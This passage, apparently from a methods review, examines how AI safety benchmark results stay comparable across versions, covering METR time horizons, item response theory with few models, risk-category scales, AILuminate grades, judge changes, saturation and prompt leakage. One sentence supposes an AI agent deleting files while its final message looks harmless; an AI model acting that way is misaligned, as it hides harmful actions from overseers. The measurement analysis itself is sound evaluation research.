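METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, provides a rare chance to check a link between versions. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, but METR changed the test much as a safety publisher would. In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

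Costa compared seven systems that had results on both versions by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

$$\log_2 Y_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 Y_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

If $\beta$ were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates would stay the same. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and an eightfold rise to about a 12-fold rise.

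METR's figures fit this. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old version and every 131 days on the new one. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the stretch in the scale accounts for most of the difference. A forecaster who joined the old series to the new one could mistake the change of test for faster progress. Since 2019, the doubling time had been about 196 days on both versions, so the distortion depends on which years an analyst looks at.

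The slope doesn't show which version is better. The new version has more long tasks, so it should measure recent models more accurately, and the old one may have understated their progress.

Seven systems is also a very small sample. The confidence interval almost includes 1, and leaving out any one system gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275. Costa also treats the old horizons as exact, although they contain errors, which usually make such a slope too small. Detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems with the same spread of scores, or about 23 for a similar link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

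These numbers depend on which systems a publisher chooses. If the shared systems' horizons had been spread twice as widely on the logarithmic scale, about 10 systems would have been enough instead of 31. Costa therefore recommends choosing anchor models in advance, from different model families and from across the whole range of earlier scores. Costa's review of measurement proposals also includes a proposal to test a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly, since these stay available.

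The scale on which an analyst compares the scores can also decide the answer. Costa fitted the six models with results on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro in four ways:

| Scale for the scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (log-odds) | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Linear (percentage points) | 1.312 |
| Logarithmic | 1.984 |

With the same data, the new test looks like the old one with a constant shift on the logit and probit scales, but clearly stretched on the linear and logarithmic scales. The scale also matters in the example of Ash and Birch, where the doubled version has a slope of 2 in percentage points but 1 in logarithms. A publisher who claims that two versions agree "apart from a constant" has to say on which scale, and should preferably choose the scale before seeing the results.

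Even a finished link can need revision. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme estimates. The tasks and the agents' results stayed the same, but the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which also changed the trend. Anyone who had linked another series to the January figures would have to recalculate the link.

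METR made this easier by publishing the data behind both versions. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still offers the 1.0 series, which runs from 2019 to November 2025, beside the current one. Readers can therefore check how much of a change comes from the new test.

### Too many prompts and too few models

IRT has a more basic problem with sample size. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard IRT software comes from human testing. An AI benchmark has far more items and far fewer test-takers than a school exam, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

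To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues simulated tables of responses based on six widely used language-model benchmarks and compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few language models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. These failures occurred even though the simulated responses were generated from IRT models and so followed the theory, which real responses may not do.

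Real datasets are often worryingly small. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, analyses one dataset with 69 models and 198 items and another with 55 models and 350 items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with 81 models and 398 items. For AILuminate's official prompts, analysts using a two-parameter model would have to estimate 24,000 item parameters from perhaps a few dozen systems.

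Low violation rates make the shortage worse. If 40 systems each respond unsafely to a prompt with a probability of 2%, there is a 45% chance that none of them fails it. If none does, the data can't show how easy the prompt is. Without extra assumptions, lowering the estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to minus infinity.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports related problems in practice. The program mirt can become unstable when nearly all models give the same response to an item. Another program, py-irt, which both *Every Eval Ever* and the HarmBench study use, gave substantially worse estimates than the other methods in the paper's simulations. The simulations also show that adding items improves the estimates of models' levels but does little to improve the item estimates, which require more models.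 Links through anchor items depend on item estimates, so a publisher can't make up for a shortage of models by writing more prompts.

More complex IRT models are harder to estimate when few AI systems have been tested. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted IRT models with two levels per system to 14 smaller benchmarks, and the estimates came close to converging for only one of the 14. Habba and colleagues had several hundred AI systems, so their success with this kind of IRT model is weak evidence that it would work with 40.

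There are reasonable replies to these objections. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. It also splits the data in half and compares the two fits to check the results. *Every Eval Ever* uses a simpler model that estimates only a difficulty for each item, which halves the number of item parameters. The HarmBench study keeps the two-parameter model as the simpler choice for its small table of results, and it compares models by how well they predict responses held back from the fit.

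None of this adds information that the responses don't contain. When no system fails a prompt and the prior is strong, the prompt's estimated difficulty is mostly the analyst's assumption. Even with a large sample, the scale depends on which models were sampled. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes this point about IRT in general and offers scales that don't depend on the population of models. Frozen anchors keep the scale's zero point fixed, but their difficulty and discrimination still describe how the original reference models behaved.

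A publisher with a few dozen systems may not need IRT to show a basic trend, because tracking scores on a core set doesn't require estimating any parameters. IRT is worth the added complexity when systems have answered different prompts, or when the publisher can use only a few anchors and wants to learn as much as possible from each.

A publisher can also make a better link possible later by keeping the verdict on every prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs item-level benchmark data. An IRT fit needs only a table of which system failed which item, so MLCommons could publish verdicts under code numbers and keep the prompt text secret.

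## Whether a new risk belongs on the existing scale

A new risk category can break the assumption behind a link, that responses to the old and new prompts depend on the same latent level. The argument against linking it has three steps:

1. A link gives correct levels only if both sets of prompts measure the same quantity.
2. A new risk category may measure a different quantity from the old categories.
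3. If it does, no link can turn a model's results in the old categories into a level for the new one.

The third step follows from the first. The second step is a claim about how AI models behave, and the evidence suggests it is true of only some new categories.

### Why the arithmetic gives no warning

Linking formulas can be applied to any two sets of scores, even if they measure different things. For example, TruthfulQA tests whether models answer truthfully, while the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether they refuse harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a correlation of −0.56 between models' levels on the two, so models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Matching means and spreads would still convert a TruthfulQA level one standard deviation above average into an AHB level one standard deviation above average, even though the best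 linear prediction is 0.56 standard deviations below average.

So the first premise holds for any link meant to preserve levels. Prediction needs only a correlation, but it can be badly wrong about individual models. If two tests correlate at $r$, the prediction errors have a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the scores being predicted. That is 76% at a correlation of 0.65, and still 46% at 0.89. A model's old results can support a forecast for a related category, but errors that large make it a poor substitute for running the new prompts.

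### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The most direct test of the second premise is also in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers eight safety benchmarks, 5,255 items and up to 192 chat models. The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, giving each chat model up to eight levels. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 chat models with a valid score on every item they kept, looking for a few underlying dimensions (factors) that could produce the correlations between those levels.

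One factor explains less than half (47%) of the variance in levels between models, which suggests that safety is not a single quantity. Two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. The researchers chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
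| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity measure | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching | Contextual harm |
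| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench levels correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness barely correlates with truthfulness (0.01) and correlates moderately with contextual harm (0.65).

The number of factors is less certain than the names suggest. One version of a standard statistical test retains three factors and another retains two. The researchers also fitted statistical models with different numbers of dimensions directly to the individual verdicts. Adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out AI models, and adding a third brought a further gain about half as large, but the two-dimensional model did best on a criterion that penalises complexity. They conclude that there are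 at least two dimensions and can't settle whether there are three. Ruling out a single dimension matters most for a benchmark publisher, because it means that one safety scale can't take in every new category.

### A category's name doesn't settle what it measures

Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA, although it is a harm-refusal test and a publisher would expect it to belong with HarmBench. AdvBench, another harm-refusal test, groups with Health-ORSC. A publisher who placed these two benchmarks by their labels would put both on the wrong scale.

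The factors may partly reflect scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as judges, both in the contextual-harm group use string matching, and the two in the truthfulness group use neither. Rescoring the Do-Not-Answer responses with HarmBench's judge would help test this explanation.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that scoring matters this much. It compared how 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some pairs on refusal or bias correlated negatively. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the paper divided formats only into language-model judges and all others, a shared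 concept no longer predicted higher correlations.

Even two judges of the same kind can disagree. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared verdicts from a Llama model and a Qwen model. The verdicts correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance, where most of the disagreement came from borderline responses. If a publisher introduces a new category together with a new judge, the category may look like a separate dimension because the judge changed.

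### New topics and new behaviours

Categories within a single benchmark usually share a judge, so differences between them usually can't be explained by a change of judge. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tested whether one level is enough for HarmBench by hiding a fifth of the verdicts and trying to predict them. The best predictive model with a single level gave the hidden verdicts a geometric mean probability of 72%. A model with separate levels for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and copyright reached 77%, as did one with a level for each of seven kinds of harm.

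Copyright differs most from the rest. Its level correlates at 0.45 with the level for direct requests and 0.60 with the level for contextual ones, while those two correlate at 0.79 with each other. This is probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorised it, as well as on whether it refuses. When the researchers removed the copyright items, using separate levels for direct and contextual requests still raised the figure, but only from about 75% to 76%.

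A single scale can also produce misleading comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall HarmBench level still differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one item still differed. The 13 differences may have come from combining several behaviours in one score, although real differences between the developers in particular areas could also have contributed.

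*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found much more unity across risk categories. On MultiJail, which has harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages, the first dimension in the responses was 7.37 times as strong as the second, so a model that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark with 14 categories, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the researchers' cutoff of 3. The sample was also narrower than 61 separate models would be, because the 61 test-takers were 16 models run under various sampling settings.

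These results are compatible if the behaviour a category tests matters more than its topic. A new category of harmful requests, such as help with sabotaging drones, may only test the same refusal behaviour again. Copying text, telling the truth and treating boys and girls alike are different behaviours from refusal, so by this reasoning the gender-stereotype test would need its own scale. But this is a guess from a handful of datasets, and Do-Not-Answer shows how easily such a guess can be wrong.

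### Over-refusal points the other way

Over-refusal is the clearest example of a category that doesn't fit on a harm-refusal scale. Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared level could predict individual verdicts on two benchmarks as well as separate levels could. Separate levels helped most when one benchmark tested refusal and the other tested over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

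This opposition isn't universal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation between violation rates and over-refusal rates across 72 models (−0.099), although there was a trade-off within some model families. Different over-refusal tests can also produce conflicting results. In *SSP-Bench*, results on XSTest, a common over-refusal test, correlated weakly and negatively with results on the benchmark's own over-refusal questions.

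Averaging opposed measures cancels out much of what they show. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* took a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then checked how closely 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the resulting ranking of models. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 after the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores.

The reversed average measures strictness well but safety poorly, because a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests. A publisher that wants to discourage both over-refusal and violations has to report a separate number for each, or state how much over-refusal it will accept in return for fewer violations.

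### When one number per benchmark is enough

Some researchers fit a single level and get good results. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted one level for each of six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models per benchmark. They aimed to reproduce each benchmark's ranking of models from fewer items. They set ten models aside, calibrated the items on the rest, and chose each new item based on the earlier responses of the model being tested.

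On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items, chosen by the method, were enough for a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. The method reduced the number of items needed by at least 80% on three other benchmarks. On HarmBench, random items did just as well. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the method hadn't reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it with about 556.

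The single levels also ranked models almost exactly as the raw safety scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. This is only weak evidence that each benchmark measures one trait, because the level and the raw score summarise the same verdicts. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be one trait, since a model can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

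The levels are also meant to separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 0.95, and their levels range from 1.19 to 6.06. But a model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 items has failed only one, and a second failure would double its failure rate, so the top of the scale depends on very few verdicts.

A single score is enough to rank models on a benchmark whose mix of items stays the same, which is useful for checking a model repeatedly during development, but it can't show where a model fails. Six items can't cover AIR-Bench's 314 fine-grained categories, and none of them would test a category that the benchmark didn't yet have.

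### A placement test for a new category

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* recommends checking whether a new benchmark measures anything the existing ones miss. A publisher could apply the same check to a proposed risk category before releasing it.

**The panel of existing models should have safety scores that still differ.** A correlation can't be calculated if every model on the panel has the same score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a perfect safety score of 1.00 on the English prompts, while 12 other models range from 0.20 to 0.91. Like a set of anchor models, the panel should also be large and include models from many developers. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, and with 100 the interval is about 0.72 to 0.86.

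It is best to run the old and new categories together, with the same judge and settings where possible, because old results may no longer describe a hosted model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that one hosted model's TruthfulQA verdicts changed on 33.6% of items over two months, when ordinary variation would explain changes on about 2%. Short tests can reduce the cost of rerunning the old categories. In the same study, three fixed sets of 25 items reproduced the rankings on its three factors with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

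**The publisher should check how well the old categories predict the new one** and compare that with how well they predict one another. Noise lowers every correlation. If the old score has a reliability of 0.9 and the new one only 0.6, two categories that measure exactly the same thing will correlate at about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.73$. A new category with few prompts and few violations can therefore look separate when it isn't. The publisher should also hide some verdicts and compare how well a shared level and separate levels predict them, as Desai and colleagues did. Leaving out all the models from one developer at a time would show whether the relationship extends to new model families.

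Desai and colleagues also offer a simple statistic for choosing between two possible homes for a test:

$$R = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed group}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current group}}$$

Each term is the average size of the test's rank correlations with the benchmarks in that group. The accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, has an $R$ of 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. The correct response to many of its questions is "not answerable", so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. The statistic ignores the signs of the correlations, so a publisher has to check them separately. Otherwise an over-refusal test could appear to belong with refusal tests even though its scores correlate negatively with theirs.

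**Place the category or report it separately**, depending on the result:

| Result on the panel | Decision |
|---|---|
| The old categories predict the new one about as well as they predict one another | Put the new prompts on the existing scale |
| The correlation is strong but negative | Start a separate scale and show it beside the old one |
| The correlation is weak and both scores are reliable | Start a separate scale |
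| The correlation is weak but the new score is unreliable | Report the category separately for now, add prompts or models, and repeat the test |

If a new category fits the existing scale, the publisher can estimate how a withdrawn model would have scored in that category, and should label the score as an estimate.

A new category can also stop fitting the existing scale over time. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models from before and after October 2024, which is reassuring. But if developers start training specifically against the new harm, violation rates in that category could fall while rates in the older categories stay the same. The publisher should therefore repeat the test on new models for each version of the benchmark.

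### Correlated risks with different harms

Two risks may need separate reporting even if models' scores on them correlate strongly. In HarmBench, most harm types other than copyright have correlations of about 0.65 to 0.85 with each other. On that evidence, harassment and chemical weapons might share a scale, but they hurt different people, and a company would respond differently to a failure in each.

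A correlation also doesn't measure how common the failures are. If three models have violation rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% in the old categories and 5%, 10% and 20% in the new one, the correlation is perfect even though the new failures are ten times as frequent. Averages can hide such a gap. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the six best models all averaged above 83% safe responses across ten areas, but none of them responded safely most of the time on privacy and impersonation.

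This objection is right about reporting, but the placement test is still useful because it shows whether results in one category can stand in for missing results in another. For some harms, readers need to see the category's own violation rate, and a publisher can still report that rate after putting a new category on an existing scale.

Measures don't have to correlate to be worth combining. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. A safety benchmark can have the same kind of overall score.

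## How old results lose their meaning while the prompts stay the same

Old results can stop meaning what they did even when a benchmark's publisher adds no categories and changes no prompts. The reference system that grades are based on can improve, and a new judge can label the same responses differently. Models can become so safe on the old prompts, or so familiar with them, that scores no longer distinguish one model from another. Even prompts chosen to keep the scale fixed can become easier at different rates.

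### A grade that depends on other systems

AILuminate gives one of five grades overall and in each category. Ghosh and colleagues define the grades as follows, where the ratio is the system's violation rate divided by the reference system's:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
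| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The reference score comes from the two accessible systems that do best on the benchmark, where "accessible" means having relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The higher of their two violation rates becomes the reference score, both overall and in each category, so at least two accessible systems always earn Good or better.

Suppose a chatbot has a constant violation rate of 1.0%, and two better accessible systems come out one after the other:

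| Two best accessible systems | Reference score | Chatbot's ratio | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% and 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.50 | Very Good |
| 0.4% and 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.67 | Good |
| 0.4% and 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.67 | Fair |

The chatbot drops two grades even though it gives no more unsafe responses than before. Using the worse of the two scores slows the decline slightly, because one outstanding new system can't set the standard alone.

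The designers calibrated the grades to the best accessible systems so that a good grade would reflect what widely available technology can achieve. They expected the reference score to improve over time and wanted the standard to rise with it. This makes sense for a buyer choosing among this year's products, but a regulator can't measure progress by counting Very Good grades, because most grades stay the same when all systems improve in proportion.

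The threshold for Excellent is fixed at 0.1% unsafe responses, so it allows comparison over time if the prompts and judge stay the same. The designers deliberately set it beyond what any system could then achieve. It allows 12 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts, but only one to the 1,000 prompts in a category, so chance has a large effect on category grades. A system with a true rate of 0.2% in a category, twice the limit, would still have about a 41% chance of an Excellent there. If the reference score ever falls to 0.2%, the threshold for Very Good, which is half the reference score, will also be 0.1%. Any system good enough for Very Good would then already be Excellent.

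Judge errors affect the two kinds of threshold differently. AILuminate's judge flags many safe responses, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that it does the same to the reference system, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. The errors don't cancel completely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, a system whose true rate of unsafe responses is 1% scores about 3%, and a reference system whose true rate is 2% scores about 4%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. Under the same judge, no system could realistically be Excellent, because even a perfectly safe one would score about 2%.

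A publisher can fix most of this by printing the violation rate and the reference score beside every grade. It could also add a second grade based on the first year's reference score. The chatbot in the example would then be graded Fair by today's standard and Very Good by the original one, so readers could see that the standard had changed.

### When a new judge takes over

Publishers who use language models as judges will want to replace them as better models come out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests whether upgrading the judge reliably makes it more accurate. It compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four labelled datasets.

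Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next, with 4 billion. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between these two models. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases was significant. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest.

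Better judges were still biased. The newest MiniMax model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. A judge that labels one response at a time can't make this mistake, and none of the datasets was about safety, so the numbers don't apply to AILuminate. The general result is still a reason not to assume that a newer judge must be more accurate.

Combining five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model usually made the same mistake each time. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors. An ensemble like AILuminate's therefore gives less protection than one would expect from its number of judges.

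However, accuracy alone doesn't show what has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways a new judge can differ from the old one, each with its own remedy. The paper uses numerical scores, so the third column below adapts its scheme to safe and unsafe verdicts.

| What changes | Effect on numerical scores | Effect on safety verdicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
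| Strictness | All scores shift, but their order stays the same | Verdicts change in one direction | Convert the scores |
| Order | Some responses overtake others | Verdicts change in both directions | Judge the old responses again, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Most responses get the same score | Nearly all responses get the same label, deserved or not | Reject the new judge |

Zhang and Yang had three pairs of open-weight judges score a pool of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 with weak proposals but more lenient with strong ones, so no single correction could fit both. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

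If someone had used these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals, switching to the newer version would have changed 37% to 59% of the selection. Some of that change would have happened without the switch, because a judge's verdicts can vary between runs. Compared with rerunning the same version, switching raised the share of the selection that changed by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

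A failure like Mistral's would be easy to miss in a safety benchmark. If only 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe will agree with a perfect judge 99% of the time. One warning sign that Zhang and Yang propose is that more than half of all scores have the same value, but every working safety judge would trigger it on such data. A publisher should instead test a new judge on a set with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. Zhang and Yang needed about 200 calls for such a check on their own material, but they set its thresholds after seeing some of the data.

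Research on safety judges also suggests that they aren't interchangeable. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), different judges' verdicts on whether a jailbreak had succeeded were only moderately correlated, so an improvement under one judge might disappear under another. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when given a definition of safety that differed from their existing one. A publisher that switches judges can therefore change the standard in practice while keeping the same written policy, because judges differ in what they classify as safe.

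Keeping the same judge doesn't remove all variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges fixed to one version still changed some verdicts between runs, and that the share of affected items varied about 40-fold across judges. Zhang and Yang add that a dated version of a hosted model doesn't guarantee frozen weights. For a long series, an open-weight judge stored by the publisher is safer. Running the old judge twice before introducing a new one shows how much disagreement is noise.

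### Judging the old responses again

The most useful remedy for a change of judge is to have the new judge label last year's saved responses as well. In this invented example, the old judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and the new one 1%, and both catch every unsafe response:

| | True rate | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| This year's model | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

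A publisher who compares last year's published 3.0% with this year's 2.4% will report an improvement. But scoring both years with the same judge, whichever judge is used, shows that the model became less safe. For a benchmark of AILuminate's size, filling in the whole table requires 12,000 extra verdicts per model and judge.

Subtracting the old judge's estimated error rate from its reported violation rate works badly when violations are rare. Suppose human raters check 1,000 safe responses and find that the old judge wrongly flagged 20 of them. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A reported violation rate of 3.0% could then mean a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1.8%.

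Old results can be rescored only if someone kept the responses, and some comparisons also need the original verdict on each item. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how scores on trust benchmarks drift between releases of open-source chat models, did not retain item-level decisions, so other researchers can reanalyse its totals but can't check which items changed. Saved responses may also lack context. An AI agent's final message, for example, may look harmless if the record leaves out the files the agent deleted along the way.

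Rescoring applies the same judge to both years' responses, but it doesn't show whether that judge is right. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of safety judges in Chinese, recommends reporting how many unsafe responses a judge catches, how often it flags safe responses to risky questions, how it treats disputed cases, and how much judges disagree in each category. A publisher needs human labels to measure the first two.

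Keeping results comparable also requires fresh human labels for each generation of models. MLCommons tuned AILuminate's judges on responses from a few systems that existed before the v1.0 release. Later models may phrase their answers differently, for instance by surrounding a dangerous detail with warnings. If the judge misses more of these responses, the reported violation rate will fall even though neither the judge nor the prompts have changed, and rerunning the same judge would repeat the error.

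### When nearly every response is safe

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, covering subjects such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factual accuracy. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty of that gap:

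$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means the top five models are statistically hard to tell apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated.

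The count of 29 depends heavily on how the number of items enters the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis. A safety benchmark with 12,000 prompts would then have an effective size of only 110. If the best model were safe 99% of the time and the fifth-best 98%, the index would be 0.69, just below "high". If all 12,000 prompts were counted, the gap would be more than six times its standard error and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little.

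A set of safety prompts can be saturated for some models and not for others. A developer whose model has a perfect score on the English prompts of AIR-BENCH Live could not use them to measure further improvement, but a buyer could still use them to reject a bad model.

A violation rate near zero is also safety developers' goal. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that saturation is no problem if the models have mastered the task. But it is hard to tell whether the models have mastered the task or the test has become too easy, and low violation rates make even large relative differences hard to detect.

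Suppose one system gives 12 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts and another gives 24. Their rates are 0.1% and 0.2%. If the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{12{,}000} + \frac{0.002 \times 0.998}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0005$$

The second system has twice as many failures, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.198 points, which barely excludes zero. In one category of 1,000 prompts, the same rates would mean one unsafe response for the first system and two for the second, too few to tell the systems apart.

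A publisher would need about 23,500 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true violation rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, but only about 200 to detect a difference between 10% and 20%. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses, each system would also get about 240 false alarms, and the standard error would rise to 0.19 points, almost twice the 0.1-point difference between the lower rates. At very low violation rates, a more accurate judge can help more than thousands of extra prompts.

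Adding harder prompts also restores resolution, but it starts a new series of results, whereas adding more prompts of the same kind lets the old series continue.

### Leaked prompts

A prompt can also become easy because developers have trained models on it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, warns that researchers can sometimes detect this contamination afterwards but can't undo it, and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the Llama 2 report's finding that over 16% of MMLU questions were contaminated.

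Leakage works differently in a safety benchmark because a model only has to learn to refuse a particular wording, not memorise an answer. Its violation rate on the leaked prompts can then fall to zero while a slightly reworded request still draws a harmful response. Developers also have good reasons to train on harmful prompts, and AILuminate publishes some practice prompts for them to use, so it can be hard to distinguish safety training from training for the test.

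Keeping the prompts secret is the obvious defence. M-GATE combines private test items with a public leaderboard, and AILuminate hides its official set. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't work. A private benchmark can also become saturated without any leak. Even with secret prompts, testers of a hosted system have to send them to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them unless an agreement prevents it.

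A publisher can look for leakage by comparing systems' scores on old prompts with their scores on unused prompts written to the same specification, such as AILuminate's reserve prompts. If a new system does much better on the old prompts than on the reserves, and older systems don't, developers have probably optimised for the old set in some way. The publisher can't tell from this comparison whether the cause was deliberate cheating or an accidental leak, but either inflates scores in the old series.

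### Regenerated prompts

Some publishers go further and regularly replace the whole test set. MMBench-Live does this for MMBench, which tests how well models understand images. Software agents collect recent pictures, write questions about them and check the answers. An update takes one to two hours, costs about $30 and produces about 5,900 new test items. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct.

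To find out whether the new version was comparable with the old one, Liu and colleagues tested six models on both:

| What they compared | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's average score | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Each model's score on each task | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The correlation of 0.89 in the first row is high, but it comes from only six models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.99. The second row is more worrying for a safety benchmark, because a developer who wants to know whether a model became worse at handling self-harm needs the category score, and averages can agree even when category scores don't.

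Scores on two versions of a benchmark can correlate perfectly even if one version is harder, because correlation ignores differences in the average and the spread. A publisher should report, alongside any correlation, the average change in score for systems tested on both versions and how much that change varies between systems.

Even a small share of faulty items matters in a safety benchmark. A generated prompt that asks for nothing harmful will produce hardly any violations, so if one batch has a larger share of these prompts than the previous one, every system will look safer.

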